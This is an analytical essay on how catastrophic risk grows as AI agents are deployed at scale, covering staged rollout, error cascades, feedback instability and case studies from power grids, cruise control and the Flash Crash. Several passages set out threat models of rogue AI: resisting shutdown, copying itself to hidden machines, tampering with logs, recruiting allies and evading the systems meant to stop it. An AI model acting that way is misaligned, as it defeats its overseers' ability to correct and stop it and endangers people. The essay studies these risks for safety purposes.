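If a developer increases the total number of trials tenfold at each stage, a first failure in the next stage is therefore very likely. This may be acceptable if failures are small and reversible, because the developer learns from each one before going further, but not if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Keeping the risk of each stage at 1% would require about 70 stages just to double the total number of trials, and their combined risk would be 50%. Staging alone can't make such a deployment safe, so the developer would need strong evidence of another kind or a way to limit the damage from a failure.

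Staging therefore works best if the early stages limit the harm agents can do as well as the number of agents. Agents might begin by proposing changes for people to approve, then make changes that people can undo, and only later make permanent ones. With each new permission, the count of trials without a failure starts from zero for that kind of action. A company that grants a new permission and multiplies the number of agents on the same day loses the chance to learn from a few agents first. A new model should likewise start with a small share of the work, even if its predecessor had an excellent record.

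Forecasts from the worst queries work well with this approach because the developer can refit the line to real queries from each stage and forecast only the next tenfold increase. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* similarly suggests that developers monitor the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecast how much longer deployment can continue at low risk. A short forecast from recent traffic is easier to trust than a single forecast from 1,000 test queries to a billion, and the developer soon finds out whether it was right.

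Each stage also has to last long enough for slow failures to appear. An error that an agent introduces into a program in the first week may do no harm until months later, and if the company has expanded tenfold by then, the same error may be in ten times as many programs. Some failures can't appear in a small trial at all. Even if a hundred agents that rarely interact all work well, 30,000 that share files and act on each other's messages may fail in ways that none of them would alone.

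## How local failures become global harm

Most failures stay local. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company suffers, but the harm may not spread any further. So to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, we need to know not only how often failures happen but also how they could add up to a catastrophe. They could do so in four main ways, and running more systems affects each differently.

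| Cause of the catastrophe | Effect of running more systems |
|---|---|
| One failure is enough by itself | The risk rises in proportion to their number, unless the other systems can stop the one that fails |
| Several failures coincide | The risk rises steeply if disaster takes a fixed number of failures, but falls if it takes a fixed share of the systems |
| One failure causes others | The risk rises slowly up to a threshold and sharply beyond it |
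| Small harms accumulate | Damage builds up to a higher level before repair balances it |

These causes can also combine. A rogue system, for example, could do more damage in a society that earlier failures had already weakened.

### Whether one rogue AI would be enough

A *rogue AI* is a system that acts against the people responsible for it and resists their attempts to stop it. People who think one could be fatal imagine a system that is better than humans at planning, persuasion and hacking, and that could copy itself to a few computers elsewhere, wait, and gain power by setting people against each other. In one scenario exercise in Washington, the AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to switch off every server in the world. This took months, and by then a copy was hiding on a few machines. Most players concluded they had lost. The exercise is evidence of what its participants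 found plausible, but the result depended heavily on the abilities they imagined the AI to have.

The players had also switched off every AI that might have opposed the rogue. Opposition from other AIs is the main reason to doubt that one rogue would be fatal. Under Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*, AIs working for people can copy whatever strategy a rogue uses to gain influence. The outcome then depends mostly on each side's starting resources, so a rogue with 1% of the world's computing power should end up with roughly 1% of the influence.

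Other AIs may not protect people from a rogue AI, for several reasons. Attack may be easier than defence, since someone who releases a dangerous virus has to succeed only once. AIs that work for people may have to wait for approval and obey the law, and removing those restrictions would give them power that people wanted to keep. A war between AIs could kill people even if the right side won. The other AIs may also be indifferent to people or side with the rogue.

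Much of the disagreement is about how long a rogue system would need to cause global harm and how visible it would be. Thousands of other systems have a good chance of noticing months of conspicuous activity, but having more defenders hardly helps if the rogue system needs only one unobserved action.

If N systems each have a small chance p of going rogue in a year, and a rogue system succeeds with probability u, the yearly risk is about N × p × u. Doubling the number of systems lowers the risk only if it cuts u by more than half.

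### A model of AIs that restrain each other

An essay titled *“Redundant” AI alignment* works out when extra systems would help. In its model, each system has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and some chance of going out of control. The others can stop it if their combined strength exceeds its capability. For a group of M defenders, that strength is

a × (sum of their capabilities) / M^c

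Here c is the cost of cooperation, and a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. The defenders form the strongest group they can.

When c is 1 or more, defenders gain nothing by cooperating. If a is also 1, only the most capable system can escape. If all systems are equally likely to go rogue, the chance of catastrophe is then p, regardless of the number of systems. Adding systems brings more attempts, but each attempt is less likely to come from the strongest system. If more capable systems are more likely to go rogue, adding systems raises the risk, because the strongest of a large group tends to be more capable than the strongest of a small one.

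When c is 0, a rogue has to be stronger than all the others combined, which is very unlikely in a large group of similar systems. In an intermediate case, where c is 0.5, 100 equal defenders are together only ten times as strong as one of them. If a is 0.37, a typical value in the essay, they can stop a rogue up to 3.7 times as capable as any one of them.

The essay combines a range of values for c and a with an average 5% chance that a system goes rogue. When systems had fairly similar capabilities, the risk of catastrophe was at most 15% with ten systems (at 95% confidence) and very probably 1% or less with 200. When capabilities varied much more widely, risks above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 systems, because one system could outclass the rest. According to the essay, these gaps should widen over time if each improvement multiplies a system's capability, in which case adding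 systems would help most early on.

These results assume that the systems don't collude. The model also counts all the other systems as defenders, although some may have gone rogue too. If there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every system go rogue at once, the risk can't fall below 1% however many systems there are. If rogue systems recruit allies, a larger population could make people less safe.

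Present-day AI fits these conditions badly. Copies of one model have similar capabilities, which helps the defenders, but they are also likely to share flaws. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, but one may be far more capable than the others. Meeting the conditions would require several comparable systems with different flaws, which is much harder to arrange than running more copies of one model.

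### When several failures have to coincide

If a disaster takes a fixed number of independent failures, having more systems makes it much more likely. With 1,000 systems that each fail on average once in a thousand years, the chance of ten or more failures in a year is about one in ten million. Doubling the number of systems to 2,000 raises the chance to about one in 22,000, roughly 400 times as high. This would apply if, for example, any ten failing agents with access to a bank's payment system could together exhaust its reserves.

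If a disaster happens only when a fixed share of the systems fail, adding systems makes it less likely. The chance that at least 1% of them fail in a year drops from about one in ten million with 1,000 systems to less than one in ten trillion with 2,000. This applies to a company whose backup capacity grows in proportion to its number of agents.

Both calculations require independence. Adding agents doesn't make a bad update to all of them any more likely, though it does increase the damage.

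### When one failure causes others

The simplest mathematical model of a cascade is a *branching process*. Each failure causes r others on average, each of those causes r more, and so on. Starting from one failure, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

provided that r is below 1. At r = 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

The table assumes that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a *Poisson distribution*. This is the usual pattern when many other systems could be affected and each has a small, independent chance of failing.

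| r | Expected total | Chance of 100 or more failures | Chance of growth without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than one in a billion | none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | none |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | none |
| 1.1 | no limit | 19% | 18% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% | 58% |

The last column comes from solving s = 1 − e^(−rs), where s is the chance that a cascade never dies out. Even at r = 1.5, 42% of cascades stop, so a population can be past the threshold and still get through several failures by luck. At r = 0.99, the average cascade totals 100 failures, but 37% of initial failures cause no others. Someone who has seen only a few incidents could therefore easily mistake an r of 1.1 for 0.9.

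*A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes how r, the average number of further failures each failure directly causes, can depend on the number of components. If a failure has a chance q of bringing down each of n other components, then r = nq. Suppose each failed agent has a one-in-20,000 chance of making any other given agent fail. With 10,000 agents, r is 0.5 and one failure leads to an average of two in total, including the first. With 30,000 equally reliable agents, r is 1.5 and one failure has a 58% chance of starting a large cascade, which would typically reach about 17,500 agents if each can fail only once.

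r rises as the company adds agents because every new agent is exposed to all the others. If each agent deals only with the same five colleagues, r need not rise. The number of connections per agent is therefore a better warning sign than the number of agents.

A cascade can also pass through different kinds of component. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) models this with a table showing how many failures of each kind a single failure of each kind causes on average. The table's largest eigenvalue, which gives the cascade's long-run growth per step, replaces r. Suppose that agents never mislead each other directly, but one failed agent in ten corrupts a shared database, and each corrupted database misleads twelve agents. Each failed agent then leads to an average of 1.2 more after two steps, so the cascade can grow without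 limit. An investigator who looked only for agents misleading each other directly would miss it.

### Evidence from power grids

Electricity grids have some of the best records of real cascades. When a transmission line switches off, its power flows through other lines, which may then overload and switch off too. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 automatic outages from ten years at one North American utility. They treated outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, which gave 5,227 cascades, and split each into stages more than a minute apart.

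Each outage led to an average of 0.29 others, well below 1, but this average (r) rose from 0.18 at the first step of a cascade to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 at the next three, then levelled off at about 0.75. If r had stayed at 0.29, we would expect 0.03 outages at the tenth step across all the cascades, but the utility had 31. A branching process with the rising values closely matched the distribution of cascade sizes.

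The engineering explanation is that each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Selection may also contribute, because cascades that start in bad conditions last longer and so supply most of the data for later steps. The method can't distinguish outages that spread from outages that share a cause. If a storm brings down two lines ten minutes apart, the method counts the first outage as the cause of the second.

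Cascades also jump over long distances. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues mapped 14 years of outages on a transmission network in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (2015). Of 6,687 cascades, 84% never went beyond the initial stage. Among those that did, 60% of the steps went to lines that were not neighbours of the previous ones, so protecting only the components next to a failure would have missed most of the spread. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles.

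Large blackouts are rare, but more common than they would be if failures were independent. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) report in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that blackout sizes in North America and several other countries approximately follow a *power law*, in which the frequency falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles. Costs rise with size about as fast as frequency falls, so large blackouts can contribute as much to total risk as small ones, or more. A branching process in which each failure causes about one more on average (r close to 1) also produces a power law. This supports the view that grids operate near the threshold, although other processes can produce power laws too.

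### Errors that pass between AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how errors spread among language-model agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in groups of agents working together, and counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it. They then fitted two per-round rates, the chance that one agent's output makes another adopt the error and the chance that an agent drops it.

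| Arrangement of the agents | Chance of passing the error on | Chance of dropping it | Share holding it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around one central agent | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| In layers | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| In layers, with links within each layer | 85% | 2% | 82% |
| No central agent | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

In one model, a small error initially spreads if the chance of passing it on, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected, exceeds the chance of correcting it. In every arrangement, the chance of passing it on was at least 14 times the chance of correcting it. Agents without a central hub were the least likely to pass errors on, but almost all of them still ended up with the error because they so rarely corrected it. Improving correction may therefore limit the spread more than rearranging the agents.

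Researchers planted errors in groups working on shared tasks. The experiment measures how far an uncorrected error spreads, but not how often errors arise in ordinary use or how much damage they do.

The model also treats an error as either present or absent, but real errors can get worse or better as they pass between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes scoring the output of each agent in a chain for false content and measuring how the score changes from one agent to the next.

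Developers may be able to estimate how errors will spread without waiting for a cascade. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without an inserted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They combined these local responses along the paths by which the agents communicate to predict how strongly a whole group would react. Across six arrangements and three models, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The study measured changes in content, so its results don't give the probability that a task fails, but they suggest that a developer could find the agents most likely to spread errors before connecting thousands of them.

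### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents even if their operators are competent and careful. These systems are *interactively complex*, which means that their parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, which means in part that they have so little time and slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene.

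His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The operators could have dealt with either fault alone, but the combination misled them for hours.

Perrow thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central procedures. He doubted that any organisation could do both, and warned that extra safety devices add complexity.

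A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations do manage both. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, rank governs routine work, but at busy moments decisions pass to whoever knows most, and a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check each other's work and report their own mistakes.

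In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the two theories, and found so many close calls that he favoured Perrow. One involved the bombers that circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base with nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar station, it could have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

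Both theories are hard to test. Perrow's supporters can say that a system with a clean record has not had its accident yet, while the Berkeley group chose to study organisations that were already successful. Perrow's description fits AI agents well, since they act within seconds and share files and tools in ways that nobody fully maps. Carrier crews also had years of practice with aircraft that changed slowly, whereas companies replace AI models within months. But companies can partly choose how tightly their agents are coupled, because they can often pause the agents or restore yesterday's files, which an operator can't do with a melting reactor core.

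### Harm that accumulates

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any single overwhelming event. The paper contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

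Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

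Accumulated damage can become dangerous as the number of systems grows. Suppose that every 1,000 agents add one unit of damage a year, society repairs 20% of existing damage each year, and it can absorb a shock only while the damage is below 100 units. With 10,000 agents, the damage levels off at 50. With 30,000, it heads towards 150 and passes 100 in the fifth year. If repair slows to 10% a year, the damage from even 10,000 agents eventually levels off at about 100. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why harm that looks tolerable each year can still be unsustainable, and why the speed of repair matters as much as the amount of harm.

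Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that collapse would be irreversible, because societies recovered from it.

Another objection is that so many interacting harms are too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity reflects reality, and that the right response is to monitor many parts of society for early signs of instability. However, she acknowledges that models of these feedbacks are still very hard to develop and validate. Without validated models, nobody can say which harms matter most or how close a threshold is.

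Part of the dispute is about definitions. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Kasirzadeh quotes, treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event, so a slow decline would not count until its final stage. Kasirzadeh's scenario also doesn't show that accumulated damage would make a modest shock fatal, because the shock it describes is an attack on the power grids of three continents, which could be disastrous even for a healthy society.

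### Containment and recovery

In a cascade among agents, the average number of new failures each failure causes, r, is roughly the number of other agents a failed agent contacts per hour, times the chance that each contact causes another failure, times the hours before someone stops the failed agent. Suppose a failed agent sends ten messages an hour, 5% of them cause another failure, and it runs for three hours. Then r = 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5, and the cascade could grow without limit. Stopping each failed agent after one hour lowers r to 0.5, and the cascade then averages two failures, including the first.

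Below the threshold, an average of θ initial failures leads to an expected total of θ/(1 − r). Halving the number of initial failures halves this total, while halving r from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts it by more than 80%, from 10 failures per initial failure to about 1.8. Near the threshold, containment can therefore reduce total failures much more than an equal proportional improvement in reliability.

**Limits on spread** reduce the number of contacts. If a company divides 30,000 agents into 100 equal groups that share nothing, a cascade can reach at most 300 agents. But agents in different groups then can't use each other's work, and a shared login service would still connect them. Checking messages has a similar effect without separating the agents. Xie and colleagues added a layer that traces where claims came from and intervenes when errors spread, and it prevented the error from taking hold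 in at least 89% of runs. Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing spread early in a cascade does the most to prevent large ones.

Checks also take less compute if developers know where to put them. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to choose which agent should receive extra documents. Compared with providing no documents, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and token use by 16%.

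**Spare capacity** makes components less likely to fail when they take over the work of one that has failed. In a 1,000-component model in Dobson and colleagues' 2007 overview, the threshold is an average load of 80%, and at 90% there is an 80% chance that every component fails. For AI agents, the scarce resource may be human attention. If reviewers can examine 50 incidents a day, the fifty-first may go unchecked and cause several more.

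Fast recovery shortens the time in which a failed agent can affect others. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) recommend monitors that can halt agents, rollback to an earlier safe state, and recovery agents that coordinate repairs. These are research proposals, and the paper doesn't measure how well they work. Recovery also has to remove the cause of the failure. In the 14 years of grid data, 23% of the steps within cascades were repeat outages of a line that had just returned to service. Similarly, an agent restored from a backup will fail again if it reads the same corrupted file.

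People may also respond to greater safety by taking more risk. Dobson and colleagues simulated a grid in which demand keeps growing and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. When operators got better at stopping small outages, these became rarer, but large ones became more frequent once the grid had adjusted. A company could repeat this pattern if it gave its agents more permissions after every quiet month. Xing and Lin suggest reducing redundancy and checks when the risk is low, to save energy and money. This is reasonable if the estimate of risk is sound, but we might also see a few quiet months with r just below 1.

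Dobson, Carreras and Newman propose setting a limit for r that is below 1 and operating the grid so that r stays under it. They expect this to have an economic cost, because the grid would have to carry less power than it could. A company that set such a limit for its agents would likewise have to leave some idle or unconnected, even in months when nothing had gone wrong.

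## How systems that each work can be unstable together

A cascade starts with a failure, but a group of systems can also become unstable when none of them has failed. Each system responds to the others as its designers intended, but together their responses amplify a small disturbance.

Suppose that a shop has one pricing agent for each product. An agent left alone corrects any error in its price at rate 1 per hour, so about 37% of the error remains after an hour. Each agent also takes account of the other prices, so if one price is £1 too high, it pushes every other price up at 2p an hour. For one agent with an error of x, this gives

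rate of change of x = −x + 0.02 × (sum of the other agents' errors)

If all N prices are too high by the same amount x, the sum is (N − 1) × x. The shared error shrinks when (N − 1) × 0.02 is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

| Agents | (N − 1) × 0.02 | An error that all the agents share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | halves in 42 minutes |
| 26 | 0.50 | halves in 83 minutes |
| 50 | 0.98 | halves in 35 hours |
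| 51 | 1.00 | stays the same |
| 52 | 1.02 | doubles in 35 hours |
| 101 | 2.00 | doubles in 42 minutes |

The agents are identical in every row, and each one meets its specification. Testing them alone or in pairs would reveal nothing wrong, but a group that is stable with 50 agents is unstable with 52.

The instability can also be hard to see at first. If one of 52 agents sets its price £1 too high, the price is only about 2p too high after ten hours. By then the other 51 prices are also about 2p too high, and this shared error doubles every 35 hours. After about eight days, all 52 prices are £1 too high. Under the formula they would keep rising for ever, but in practice something would stop them, such as customers refusing to pay.

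Stability here depends on the total push on each agent, not the number of agents. If each agent divided a fixed amount of attention among all the others, so that their combined push never exceeded 0.5, a group of any size would be stable. The table also shows that shared errors take longer to fade as the group approaches its limit, which could serve as a warning sign. The shop would have to watch the average price to notice this, since errors specific to one agent fade quickly in every row.

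### Loop gain and the small-gain theorem

In control theory, the *gain* of a system is the largest ratio between the size of its response and the size of the disturbance that causes it. The *loop gain* is the product of the gains around a loop of systems that affect each other. According to the *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames published in 1966, a loop of stable systems is itself stable if every disturbance comes back smaller after one trip around the loop. For two systems with gains g₁ and g₂, the condition is

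g₁ × g₂ < 1

If one agent turns a change of 1 into a change of 0.8, and a second turns a change of 1 into 1.1, the loop gain is 0.88. Disturbances die out because the first agent shrinks them by more than the second amplifies them. If the second agent's gain rises to 1.3, the loop gain is 1.04 and the small-gain theorem no longer guarantees stability.

For N pricing agents, the loop gain g is (N − 1) × 0.02. A loop gain below 1 can still cause trouble, because the agents amplify any steady outside influence on all their prices. Each price moves 1/(1 − g) times as far as a lone agent's would, which is the same formula as for a cascade below its threshold. With 50 agents, g is 0.98 and every price moves 50 times as far.

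The theorem depends only on the size of responses, not their direction, so a loop with a gain above 1 can still be stable if one system opposes the other, as a thermostat opposes a rise in temperature. Because the theorem requires only an upper limit on each system's gain, it also applies to systems whose inner workings nobody understands, as long as such a limit can be established.

That limit is hard to find for language models. Yu and colleagues measured how much an agent's output changes with its input, which is a rough version of gain, but their measurements describe typical responses rather than the largest possible one. Angell and colleagues found, by rewording requests, that even a small change in input can produce an enormous change in output. A rule outside the model could set the limit, for example by letting a pricing agent pass on at most half of any change it sees in other prices.

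### Large systems with random connections

The pricing agents all push each other in the same direction. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked what happens if the effects are random. He considered S species, each of which would return to its normal numbers if left alone. Any two of them interact with probability C, the *connectance*. An effect is as likely to be positive as negative, and σ is the standard deviation of the strengths. If each species returns to normal at rate 1, a large system is almost surely stable if

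σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if σ√(SC) is above 1. Allesina and Tang (2012) explain the condition with a picture. Every pattern in which the species can move together has its own rate of growth or decay. Plotted as complex numbers, these rates fill a circle centred on −1, and the radius of the circle is σ√(SC). Once the radius exceeds 1, part of the circle crosses zero, and the patterns in that part grow.

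The table gives the limit on σ when each system interacts with a tenth of the others.

| Systems (S) | Others that each one interacts with, on average | Largest σ that is almost surely stable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 0.10 |
| 30,000 | about 3,000 | 0.018 |

A tenfold increase in the number of systems lowers the limit on push strength only by a factor of about three, because random pushes partly cancel out. If the pricing agents' pushes of 0.02 were in random directions, the shop could run almost 2,500 agents instead of 50. Copies of one AI model seem more likely to push in the same direction, because they tend to interpret the same information the same way, so May's formula could overestimate how many copies can run together stably.

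May also found that stability depends on how the links are arranged. In an example with 12 species and 15% connectance, hardly any random systems were stable. When the same number of links connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35% were stable. Dividing agents into groups can therefore prevent instability as well as limit cascades.

The main objection is that real networks are not random. Complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common, although theory predicts that they should be less likely than simple ones to recover from small disturbances (Jacquet et al., 2016). In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang extend May's calculation to particular kinds of relationship and find that predator-prey relationships stabilise a system, while competition and mutual benefit destabilise it. A stable predator-prey network can be of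 any size and complexity, as long as each pair is tightly coupled.

However, making a network more realistic doesn't always make it more stable. The same paper proves that predator–prey networks are less likely to be stable if they have the structure of real food webs or if a large majority of their interactions are weak. The objection is a good reason not to apply May's numbers directly to AI agents, but it doesn't show that they overstate the risk of instability. An agent and a monitor that corrects it are somewhat like prey and predator, because more errors lead to more corrections, which reduce the errors. Two agents that build on each other's work are more like species that benefit each other. Unstable combinations of species have also had a long time to disappear, whereas a company can connect thousands of agents in a day.

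### Who influences whom, and in which direction

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, applies similar mathematics to AI systems that keep adapting. The paper, a single-author preprint from August, uses a linear model. Each agent returns to rest at a rate α, and the other agents act on it with a total strength γ, divided among those it has links with. The group becomes unstable when γ exceeds the *critical coupling*

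γ* = α / |λ|

Here λ is the most negative eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents influence which. Each eigenvalue corresponds to one pattern of joint motion. In a pattern with a strongly negative eigenvalue, linked agents move in opposite directions.

For five agents with α at 0.10, the critical coupling is 0.40 when every agent is linked to every other, 0.124 in a ring and 0.10 in a star, where four agents are linked only to a hub. The star is the least stable because the hub can move one way while the other four move the opposite way. In the fully linked group, some linked agents always have to move in the same direction, which weakens the destabilising effect. Agents in a ring of five can almost alternate, but two neighbours have to move the same way because the number is odd. By the same formula, a ring of six would have the same critical coupling as the star.

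These results depend on the sign of the coupling. Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards an average of the other agents and a shared target. In the equation, however, the term for the other agents has a minus sign, so an agent moves down when the others are up. Disagreements therefore grow, while motion shared by all the agents dies out fastest. An earlier version of the proof had the sign wrong, which made the shared motion appear to cause the instability. The second and third rows below come from changing the coupling in the same model.

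| How an agent reacts when the others move up | What can grow | All linked | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It moves down (Nagaraj's equation) | Disagreement | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| It moves up, like the pricing agents | Shared movement | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| It closes part of the gap between itself and their average | Nothing | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In the first row, linking every agent to every other is four times as safe as linking them in a star, but in the other two rows both arrangements are equally safe. A company that knows which agents are connected, but not how they react to each other, can't tell which row applies. Real agents probably react in a mixture of these ways.

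Nagaraj tested the formula only in simulation and found critical couplings of 0.404, 0.120 and 0.100, close to the predicted values. Because the simulation uses the same linear model as the formula, the match confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real AI systems, as Nagaraj acknowledges.

The paper also simulates ten agents with a small hidden drift. None of them exceeded its own alarm level of twice the normal value, but their total exceeded a joint alarm level of 1.5 times normal. This result largely reflects the different alarm levels, because both the average agent and the total were about 1.66 times normal. If the individual alarms had also been set at 1.5 times normal, nine of the ten agents would have triggered them. A joint alarm can still be set lower without causing many false alarms, because random variation matters less in a total.

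### Delay, adaptation and switching

Timing can make a loop unstable even if every correction is in the right direction for the error the system measured. If a system corrects an error at a rate of 1 per hour but uses information more than π/2 (about 1.57) hours old, it keeps correcting after the error has gone, and each overshoot is larger than the last. If it corrects twice as fast, it can tolerate only half the delay.

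Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider one AI agent that controls a physical system with some delay, adapts its own settings and switches between strategies. With fixed settings and no delay, the system settles at a certain rate, which the paper calls a "stability budget". Adaptation, delay and switching each reduce this rate, and the system is stable as long as the rate stays above zero. The table gives the numbers from the paper's two simulations.

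| | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of settling | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Used by adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Used by delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Used by switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | 0.217 | −4.662 |

Switching between strategies can destabilise a system even if each strategy works on its own. A strategy that eventually brings a system to rest may temporarily increase some errors, and an agent that switches too soon can get the increase from each strategy without the decline that should follow. Eslami and Yu simulated two stable strategies and found that the agent had to stay with each for roughly 1.3 seconds on average to avoid instability. An agent that always chooses whatever currently looks best can easily switch too often. A simple remedy is to require clear evidence before each switch, so that the agent doesn't react to every small change.

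The unstable case in the table is a poor test of the budget, because adaptation and switching each exceeded the whole budget on their own. A better test varied delay and switching together, and longer delays did require slower switching. Staying within the budget is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a system that exceeds it may still be stable. The constants in this condition would also be hard to estimate for a language model.

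The theory doesn't yet cover several agents, but Eslami and Yu point out a problem that would arise with them. One team might make its agent adapt faster while another gives its agent a slower tool. Each change could be acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed the budget, and neither team would have the information to notice.

### Cruise control that amplifies braking

Traffic is one example. *Adaptive cruise control* automatically brakes and accelerates a car to keep it at a chosen distance from the one ahead. A line of cars is *string stable* if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a mathematical model to each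 car's behaviour. All seven were string unstable at both their closest and widest following distances.

The researchers then put seven identical cars behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one in front, so the drop of 6 miles per hour grew to about 25 by the last car. That car fell below 25 miles per hour, the speed at which its cruise control switches off, and the driver had to take over.

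If the growth was the same at every car, each one amplified the dip by about 23%. The first follower would have slowed by a little over 7 miles per hour instead of 6, a difference its driver might not have noticed. The car would also have passed any test of whether it keeps a safe distance.

Testing a short line of cars may not reveal the problem either. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) examines a luxury electric car that was also string unstable. Lines of moderate length damped a slowdown, but in longer lines the disturbance eventually grew. This can happen because such a car amplifies some frequencies and damps others, and the amplified part may start out small.

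These tests are much better evidence of instability than the simulations of AI agents, since they involved real products on real roads. They don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also cause traffic jams for no obvious reason. The eight-car test used only one of the seven car models, but it braked more sharply than its fitted model had predicted, so the fitted models may understate the instability.

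### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what is now called the Flash Crash. A fund manager was using a program to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that regulators found the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders first bought the contracts and then sold them, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster. The traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves because there were too few other buyers.

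The program followed its instructions throughout. Its designers may have intended the 9% rule to keep its sales small compared with the market, which it would do if volume came from independent buyers. But suppose each contract it sold changed hands m times within a minute. Each contract sold in one minute would then cause the program to sell 0.09 × m more in the next. This loop gain is below 1 when m is 11 and above 1 when m is 12.

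At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., while prices rose. Slides by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to this halt.

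The recovery began while the program was still selling, so it did not depend on removing the original seller. This fits the view that the halt worked by interrupting the loop. But this was a single event, and buyers might have returned around then anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the halt had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

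A safeguard that covers only part of a market can make a disruption worse. During one market disruption, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' hypothesis that this difference worsened the disruption. A company that pauses its own agents could have the same problem if other companies' agents keep trading with each other.

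### Safety as a property of the control structure

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe, because safety depends on the system's whole control structure. This structure includes everything that keeps a process within safe limits. For an AI agent, that means its permissions and monitors, the staff who review its work, the company's managers and the regulators above them. In her view, accidents happen when this structure fails to enforce a necessary limit, whether or not a component has broken.

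One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had made sure that the software would ignore the signal.

An essay that takes its title from Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the idea to AI. Controlling a process requires information about it, an understanding of that information, a way to decide and the means to act. If an AI agent tampers with its logs, the company running it loses information, and if the agent copies itself to other computers, the company may also lose the means to stop it. Delays matter at every level, and Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to change and so fall behind the technology. The essay adds that, unlike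 ordinary machines, AI can influence the institutions meant to control it, for instance through lobbying or propaganda.

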